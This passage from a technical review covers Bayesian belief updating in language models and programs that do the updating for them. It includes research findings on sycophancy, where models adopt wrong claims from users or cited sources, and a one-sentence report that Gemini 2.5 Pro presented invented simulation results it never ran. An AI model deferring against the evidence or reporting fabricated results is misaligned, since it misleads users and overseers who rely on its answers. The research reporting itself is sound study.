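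The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't show whether the models moved it too far or not far enough.

### One number or five

Jhang also varied the answer format. The model gave either a single probability or five estimates, each with a weight, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. The five estimates are all guesses at the same probability, unlike the five levels of a preference scale.

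Single numbers were often close to 0% or 100%. For the rates below, Jhang counted any answer of at most 5% or at least 95% as close. Supporting evidence can barely raise an answer that is already near 100%.

| Model | Near 0 or 100%: one number | Near 0 or 100%: five estimates | Movement: one number | Movement: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
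| gpt-oss-120b | 14% | 4% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 39% | 23% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32% | 23% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

Using five estimates made every model give extreme answers less often. For the two smallest models in the table, it also reduced the response to evidence by 43% and 68%, so a less extreme distribution is not necessarily better.

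The result also depends on how the researcher combines the estimates. In one item, a woman is using a computer, and the new sentence puts her at a counter in an Apple Store. Gemma 4 26B then gave most weight to an estimate of 15% and less to estimates of 35% and 55%. Its top-weighted estimate fell 60 points and its weighted average fell 17 points, but its unweighted average rose 17 points. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the top-weighted estimate moved furthest in the right direction on average and the unweighted average moved least.

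Jhang tested written reasoning before the answer only in a small exploratory experiment, with two older OpenAI models and 30 scenes. The table averages the factual and hearsay versions. "Right order" is the chance that a randomly chosen supporting sentence raised the probability more than a randomly chosen weakening one.

| Format | GPT-4o mini: movement | GPT-4o mini: right order | GPT-4.1 mini: movement | GPT-4.1 mini: right order |
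|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 21.6 | 91% | 20.5 | 86% |
| Two to four sentences of reasoning, then one number | 19.7 | 92% | 21.2 | 92% |
| Five weighted estimates | 13.2 | 85% | 12.0 | 86% |
| Five estimates without weights | 18.7 | 91% | 18.3 | 91% |

Reasoning preserved nearly all of the movement and reduced the share of answers near 0 or 100% from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1 mini. For small models like these, reasoning looks like a safer way to reduce extreme answers than asking for weighted estimates.

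### The order of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not matter. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A model played the court, received the evidence over three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one version and last in the other.

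The six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all gave guilty verdicts more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Comparing verdicts across orders doesn't require knowing how strong each piece of evidence is, so it is more robust than a comparison with an estimated posterior.

The conviction rates the paper lists in figures can't show the size of the effect because they come from the first round, when the model had seen different evidence in each order. In that round, GPT-5, told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases in one order and 22% in the other.

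Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models discount later, weak evidence when it contradicts earlier, strong evidence. The models did not ignore it, because convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed. A formula that the researchers use elsewhere in the study, Grether's model, shows how a partial discount could arise. With two hypotheses, it becomes

new log odds = α × old log odds + β × strength of the new evidence

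Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the prior belief (α) and the new evidence (β), measured in log-odds. If α is above 1, the model overweights its prior belief, and early evidence gains weight at every later step. For example, if a model starts at 50% and sees one strong piece of evidence for guilt (+2) and two weaker pieces against it (−1 each), Bayes' rule returns it to 50% whether the strong piece comes first or last. With α = 1.2 and β = 1, the belief ends at 66% if the strong piece comes first and at 35% if it comes last.

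An assistant with this bias would give too little weight to a correction made late in a conversation. But reordering four rounds had no significant effect on the trained flight models.

### Corrections about taste and about fact

How far a correction should move a belief depends on what the user is likely to know:

new odds = old odds × P(the user says this if it is true) ÷ P(the user says this if it is false)

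Suppose an assistant gives a 30% chance that a user prefers flight A to flight B. It recommends B, and the user replies, "No, I prefer the other one." People usually know which of two flights they want. If a user who prefers A would say this 95% of the time and a user who prefers B 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the probability that the user prefers A should rise to 89%.

Suppose the user insists on a date for a treaty, and before that the assistant gave the date a 10% chance of being right. If the user would insist on it 60% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the assistant's probability should rise only to 18%. Repeating the claim adds no evidence if someone who has said it once is equally likely to say it again whether or not it is true, because the likelihood ratio for the second statement is then 1.

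A correction about taste is strong evidence of which flight the user prefers but much weaker evidence of why. In the sample flight conversation, the model assigned a 93.2% probability to a preference for later departures after one correction. That update was far too large, but it wasn't deference to the user, who had said nothing about departure times.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) examines how models update their answers to factual questions, using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the claim when it came from the user, and more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better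 record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

The user's claim had about the same effect when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the answer. This counts against the idea that the models were mainly seeking the user's approval, although *BayesBench* found that taking part in a conversation made models more lenient towards the user.

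Models that were less willing to adopt the user's suggestions were also less willing to adopt those from credible sources. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow credible sources. Shapira and colleagues tested only factual questions, but their results suggest that a prompt written to stop a preference assistant from accepting false claims could also make it slower to accept that a user prefers a different flight.

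### Separating a justified shift from deference

Measuring deference requires an estimate of how far the model's probability should have moved. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calculates one from the model's own probabilities. The model states the probability of an outcome X, the probability of some evidence E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives a reference posterior. If these are 40%, 60% and 30%, the reference is (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 57%. Comparing the model's updated probability with the reference tests whether its numbers are consistent with each other, so the method works for moral and cultural questions that have no agreed answer.

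The researchers also ask the model directly for the probability of X given E in three versions of the prompt. One contains no opinion, one says a named third party believes X, and one says "I believe X". The difference between the last two isolates the effect of the opinion being the user's. The researchers measure each shift in log odds. If the model answers 65%, 68% and 75%, the third party's opinion adds 0.13, and attributing the opinion to the user instead adds another 0.34.

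The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it was acceptable in a given country. The table gives the average shifts when each model wrote a single percentage. The last column applies the user's extra effect to a belief of 50%.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra effect of the user | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
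| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The user's extra effect was statistically significant for every model but very small for the last two. It also depended on how the researchers asked. When they took five answers per question, the effect for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

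Atwell and colleagues report that deference to the user increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards X, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. Deference pushed the model further towards X in both cases, so when this brought it closer to the reference, the error fell by accident and not through better reasoning.

The models' stated probabilities were inconsistent with each other even when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion. They typically differed from the reference by 20 to 45 percentage points, and adding the user's opinion changed the overall difference by at most 6 points. For these models, deference to the user was a small problem compared with inconsistent updating.

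The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of an opinion being the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model had partly learned to follow opinions regardless of who held them. A second method trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to the reference. This reduced the combined effect of the opinion and its source from 1.16 to 0.70, and the reduction held when the researchers took five answers per question.

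For preferences, the comparison with a third party would mistake a correct update for deference. "Emma prefers the cheaper flight" is almost no evidence about the user, while "I prefer the cheaper flight" is strong evidence, so the model should update much more on the second. A preference test should instead count the user's statement as evidence and treat only movement beyond the resulting posterior as deference. In the earlier example, the correction justifies a rise from 30% to 89%, or 2.94 in log odds. A model that went to 97% would have moved 1.38 too far, and one that stopped at 60% would have given the user too little weight. In the flight task, a researcher could calculate that posterior exactly, without relying on the model's own likelihoods.

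## Letting a program do the updating

A language model can interpret what the user says while an ordinary program stores the distribution and applies Bayes' rule. This is an alternative to fine-tuning the model to update better. In the flight-booking study, an external program only turned the model's stated distribution into a recommendation. In the systems below, a program usually also does the updating.

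### Dividing the work

The program starts with a list of possible users and a probability for each. When a message arrives, the model estimates how likely each kind of user would be to write it. The program multiplies each probability by that estimate and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It then uses the new distribution to choose a recommendation or the next question.

In the earlier two-feature example, the user first chose a short, expensive flight over a long, cheap one. Suppose the user now adds, "That's more than I wanted to pay." The second row below shows the model's estimates, which are invented for this example, and the program calculates the rest.

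| Price level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the message (%) | 4.2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Chance of writing this message (%) | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Product (%) | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Belief after the message (%) | 13.7 | 32.9 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 12.3 |

The message is only about price, but it also changes the estimate of how much the user cares about duration, because the program keeps a probability for each of the 24 possible users. The probability that the user strongly prefers short flights rises from 37.5% to 54.8%, since someone who minds the cost and still took the expensive flight probably wanted to save time.

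Handa and colleagues (2024) built an early version, with a language model talking to the user and a Bayesian method maintaining the belief. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2023) also paired a language model with a probabilistic model to get better questions about preferences. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, adapted Handa's method to renting a home. Their language model interviews the renter and ranks the features of a home by importance. The program then draws each feature's weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with

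variance = (variance of the feature ÷ largest variance of any feature) × (1 ÷ rank)

If two features vary equally across listings, the one ranked first typically gets twice the weight of the one ranked fourth. The ranking affects only the likely size of a weight, not whether it is positive or negative. The program uses the weights to answer made-up comparisons between homes, fits its starting belief to those answers, and then updates on the renter's own choices.

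A model's ranking of features can be useful even when the weights it gives them are not. In tests with simulated renters, asking the model for weights directly worked worse than using the same starting weights for everyone. Sampling weights from the model's ranking gave 25% better accuracy at predicting which of two homes a renter would prefer.

### Combining a remark with an action

In *QuickLAP*, a driver corrects a semi-autonomous car by steering and speaking at the same time. The program keeps a weight for how much the driver cares about each of up to six features, such as speed, lane position and distance from traffic cones. A driver who swerves around a cone also leaves the centre of the lane, so a program that learned only from the steering would lower the weight for lane position.

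Two calls to GPT-4o interpret the remark. The first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. The second estimates how far each weight should shift and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then updates each weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (V × physical change + suggested shift) ÷ (P × V + 1)

The physical change is how much the driver's steering altered the feature. V is the variance of the model's suggestion, which is small when the model is confident. P determines how close the program keeps the new weight to the old one. P is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one, so the weights of irrelevant features barely change.

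V comes from the confidence m:

V = k² × (1 − m)² ÷ (m + 0.001)²

Suppose that k is 1, the steering raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4, and the model suggests a shift of 2.

| Model's confidence | V | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 15.84 | 0.50 |

At high confidence, the weight moves almost as far as the model suggests. At low confidence, the change is close to the 0.4 that the steering alone would produce.

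The formula finds the most probable weights, but the program does not carry forward their uncertainty. It sets a new P from each remark, so the tenth correction can move a weight as far as the first. Both GPT-4o calls also receive the physical change as input, so the same change can count twice, once directly and once through the suggested shift.

The researchers simulated a driver with known weights in four scenes. The table shows the average squared difference between the learned and true weights after rescaling both sets.

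| Scene | Steering only | Steering plus relevance marks | Full method | Reduction from steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's headline reduction of over 70% holds only in the two simplest scenes. Clearer remarks also lowered the error. Across the scenes, the average error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 with "Be careful."

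A version that used GPT-4o's suggested shifts but left the steering out of the formula did about as well in simulation, with an error of 0.202 in the hardest scene. But with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had a lower error than either steering or language alone. These drivers often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which match no single feature, and the formula then relied more on the steering. One driver told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. The drivers were all copying a demonstration, so the study tested whether they could teach an assigned preference, not their own.

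### Hypotheses that nobody listed in advance

A program can't update the probability of something missing from its list. Filbry and colleagues faced this problem in a guessing game where the answer could be any animal. At every turn, their language model proposes new animals that fit the answers so far. The researchers then ask the model whether each candidate fits all the questions and answers, and record the probability of "yes". A program drops candidates below 20% and rescales the rest.

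The model scores each candidate against the whole history, so an animal proposed after question 12 still has to fit all 12 answers. Strict Bayesian updating could never add it, because its earlier probability was zero. However, each score combines many pieces of evidence in a single judgement, so the model is still doing the updating itself.

To check those judgements, the researchers also had the model play each animal and answer one question at a time. A program then multiplied the probabilities. Here is an invented example in which the answers to "Does it swim?" and "Does it have fur?" were both yes.

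| Candidate | Swims | Has fur | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 95% | 98% | 93.1% | 59% |
| Dog | 60% | 99% | 59.4% | 38% |
| Duck | 95% | 5% | 4.8% | 3% |

A consistent model would produce the same distribution either way. Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged from the product of their own answers after a few questions. Reasoning reduced the mismatch for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. The comparison tests only whether a model's judgements agree with each other, so a model that consistently treated ducks as having fur could still pass.

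### Choosing the next question

Once a program has a distribution, it can work out which question should teach it the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the possible outcomes. Entropy is 1 bit for an even choice between two outcomes and 0 when the outcome is certain. The value of a question is then

expected gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the animal is known

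If otter and dog are the only candidates left and are equally likely, the program could ask, "Does it live in rivers?" The answer would be yes 95% of the time for an otter and 5% of the time for a dog, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Asking "Does it swim?" would gain only 0.14 bits, because many dogs swim too.

BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues published in 2026, works this way. The model proposes animals and questions and estimates, for each pair, the chance that the answer is yes. The program treats the remaining animals as equally likely and calculates the gain from each question. Choudhury and colleagues found that this worked better than leaving everything to the models of the time.

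When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three recent open models that reason before answering, the program no longer had a consistent advantage. They prompted the models to list up to 10 animals and 10 questions, calculate the gains themselves and ask the best question. The models matched BED-LLM over the course of the game and sometimes did better. The game was familiar and had yes-or-no answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences, where the model also has to judge how a user's tastes lead to choices. The researchers still recommend storing an explicit belief, so that answers stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect the belief.

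Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, use entropy to train a model to ask better questions, without a program that keeps a distribution over preferences. They have the model list the five films it would recommend, and repeat this five times. Each film's share of the 25 places serves as its probability, with higher places counting for more. The reward for a turn is

reward = entropy before the turn − entropy after the user's reply

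If we ignore the extra weight given to higher-ranked films, the entropy is 4.6 bits when all 25 films differ and 2.3 bits when the five lists are identical. In 300 conversations between people, the entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to prefer whichever of two replies earned more of this reward. One version of the reward measured the fall in entropy over a single turn, and another measured it over the rest of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model recommended the target film.

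| Training | INSPIRED conversations | ReDial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 25.4 |
| Rival reward | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Entropy over one turn | 27.9 | 31.6 |
| Entropy over the conversation | 27.0 | 32.8 |

The rival reward used both the correct film and another model's rating of how interactive the reply was. The entropy reward improved on it by at most 3 points, but it can be computed without the correct film, which a company rarely knows.

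However, the reward measures confidence, not accuracy. A reply that leads the model to settle on the wrong five films lowers the entropy just as much as one that leads it to the right five. With an exact posterior, a question's expected gain reflects how much the assistant should learn from the answer. A model that updates too strongly on answers can earn the reward without learning as much.

### Showing the model only the distribution

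Even when a program computes the probabilities exactly, a model that can also read the conversation may react to the wording or order of earlier messages. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, prevent this by hiding the conversation from the model. Their program applies Bayes' rule to each observation and gives the model only the resulting posterior probabilities and a fixed description of the task. They prove that the evidence then affects the model's choices only through the posterior, so two histories with the same posterior lead to the same choice, apart from random variation.

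They tested the engine with GPT-4o on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

Two sounds that agree raise the probability to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so it is worth listening again after the first sound.

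GPT-4o didn't do this when it saw only the latest sound or when it kept a written summary of its belief. In both cases it opened a door immediately in every game and succeeded in 32 of 40 (80%). When the program gave it the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 (95%). In a separate run with the same settings, it succeeded in only 21 of 25 (84%), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

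The second task was a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, and the engine's score on it was not clearly different from the others. The abstract lists six competing methods and reports improvements on both tasks, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six because of the cost.

Exact probabilities also help only if the model can act on them, and untrained Gemma 2 9B could not do so reliably in the flight test. An assistant built on such a model would need a program to choose the flight as well as update the probabilities.

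### Letting the model write the program

A developer doesn't have to write the updating program in advance. Filbry and colleagues tested a harder version of their protein task, in which the probabilities have no simple formula and have to be estimated by simulation. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as the method it needed. It had no way to run a simulation, so it described the procedure and reported invented results.

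| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning plus code | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With access to Python, the model wrote a correct simulation, and the total variation distance between its answer and the correct posterior fell from 0.59 to 0.02. Code can also save computation. On the easier proteins, reasoning models often reached the right answer and then rechecked it for thousands of words, and that extra text would add up over a long conversation.

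The prompt included every probability Gemini needed for the simulation. A model writing a program for a flight assistant would have to come up with its own rule for how preferences affect choices, and that rule could be wrong even if the code ran correctly.

### Correcting the model's probabilities

If a model's probabilities are wrong in a regular way, a program can learn to correct them. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, studied this with two agents that each see half of a maze and take turns sending probabilities for the next move. They describe two distortions in one formula, written here for a yes-or-no question:

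reported = 0.5 + c × (own belief − 0.5) + λ × (other agent's report − 0.5)

An agent with c above 1 is overconfident, and one with λ above 0 is anchored on what the other agent reported. If c is 1.5 and λ is 0.5, an agent that believes 70% after hearing 60% reports

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 85%

The correction has to use both the agent's report and the other agent's previous message. A report of 85% corresponds to a belief of 73% if the other agent had said 50%, but to a belief of 60% if the other agent had said 90%. The researchers therefore train a small network to predict the correct answer from the two messages. They prove that, with enough data, the network recovers the undistorted belief in a simplified version of the problem.

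They first tested the correction on small models they had trained on mazes and then distorted with this formula. The distortions made the agents' performance collapse over four rounds. A correction that used both messages recovered nearly all of the loss. One that used only the agent's own report recovered much of the loss from overconfidence, but its remaining errors built up from round to round.

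The results were more modest for four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano), whose errors don't necessarily follow the formula. For three of the four, sending written probabilities worked no better than naming a move. After training on 100 mazes, the correction at least doubled the success rate in the fourth round, but the rate remained far below that of the small trained models.

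Part of the improvement came from a simple pattern in the mazes. The route ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction of "up" or "left" with 50% for down and 50% for right. This rule worked about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4 nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

A flight assistant could learn a similar correction from past customers by comparing its probabilities with the flights they later chose. With a separate correction for each kind of message, it could also learn to give a stated preference more weight than a claim about a fact. But no correction can restore information missing from the model's probabilities. If the model gives the same distribution for users who love early flights and users who hate them, correcting that distribution won't tell them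 apart.

### What the exact calculation depends on

The program's arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't check the model's estimates, and small errors in them can accumulate. Suppose five messages in a row reveal nothing about whether a user prefers cheap flights, but each time the model estimates that a user who does would be 1.5 times as likely to write the message as one who doesn't. The program multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises a belief of 50% to 88%. If a user complains about the price twice and the program treats the complaints as independent, it counts the same evidence twice, which also raises the belief too far.

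Asking the model for so many estimates also takes time. Scoring a message separately for each user in the flight task would take 624 estimates. A remark about price alone needs only five, one for each level, but someone has to decide that the remark is only about price.

The fixed list of features is harder to work around. A traveller may want to avoid a certain airport, arrive in time for dinner or fly with an airline their mother trusts. A program that tracks only price, duration, stops and departure time has no feature for these preferences. If the traveller rejects a cheap flight because of the airport, the program will treat the choice as evidence of a taste for expensive flights, and Bayes' rule will raise the probability of that taste each time this happens.

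Eichelbeck and colleagues partly avoid writing the list by hand by training a neural network to compress the details of each home into a few numbers. The program then learns preferences over those numbers, which improved its final accuracy at ranking pairs of homes by 12%. But the numbers have no obvious meaning, so it is harder to explain to a renter what the program has inferred about their preferences. The numbers also still omit any detail missing from the listings.

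A program can at least detect some of these failures. Chattopadhayay and Halder's engine raises a warning when an observation is impossible under its model of the world. In the flight task, the equivalent would be a series of choices that none of the 624 users would make. The assistant could then ask the language model to suggest a missing feature and rescore the whole conversation with it, much as the animal game adds new candidates. This warning works only if the likelihood gives mistaken choices zero probability. Real users make mistakes, so they require a softer likelihood under which every choice is possible, and the program would have to look for choices that are too improbable instead.
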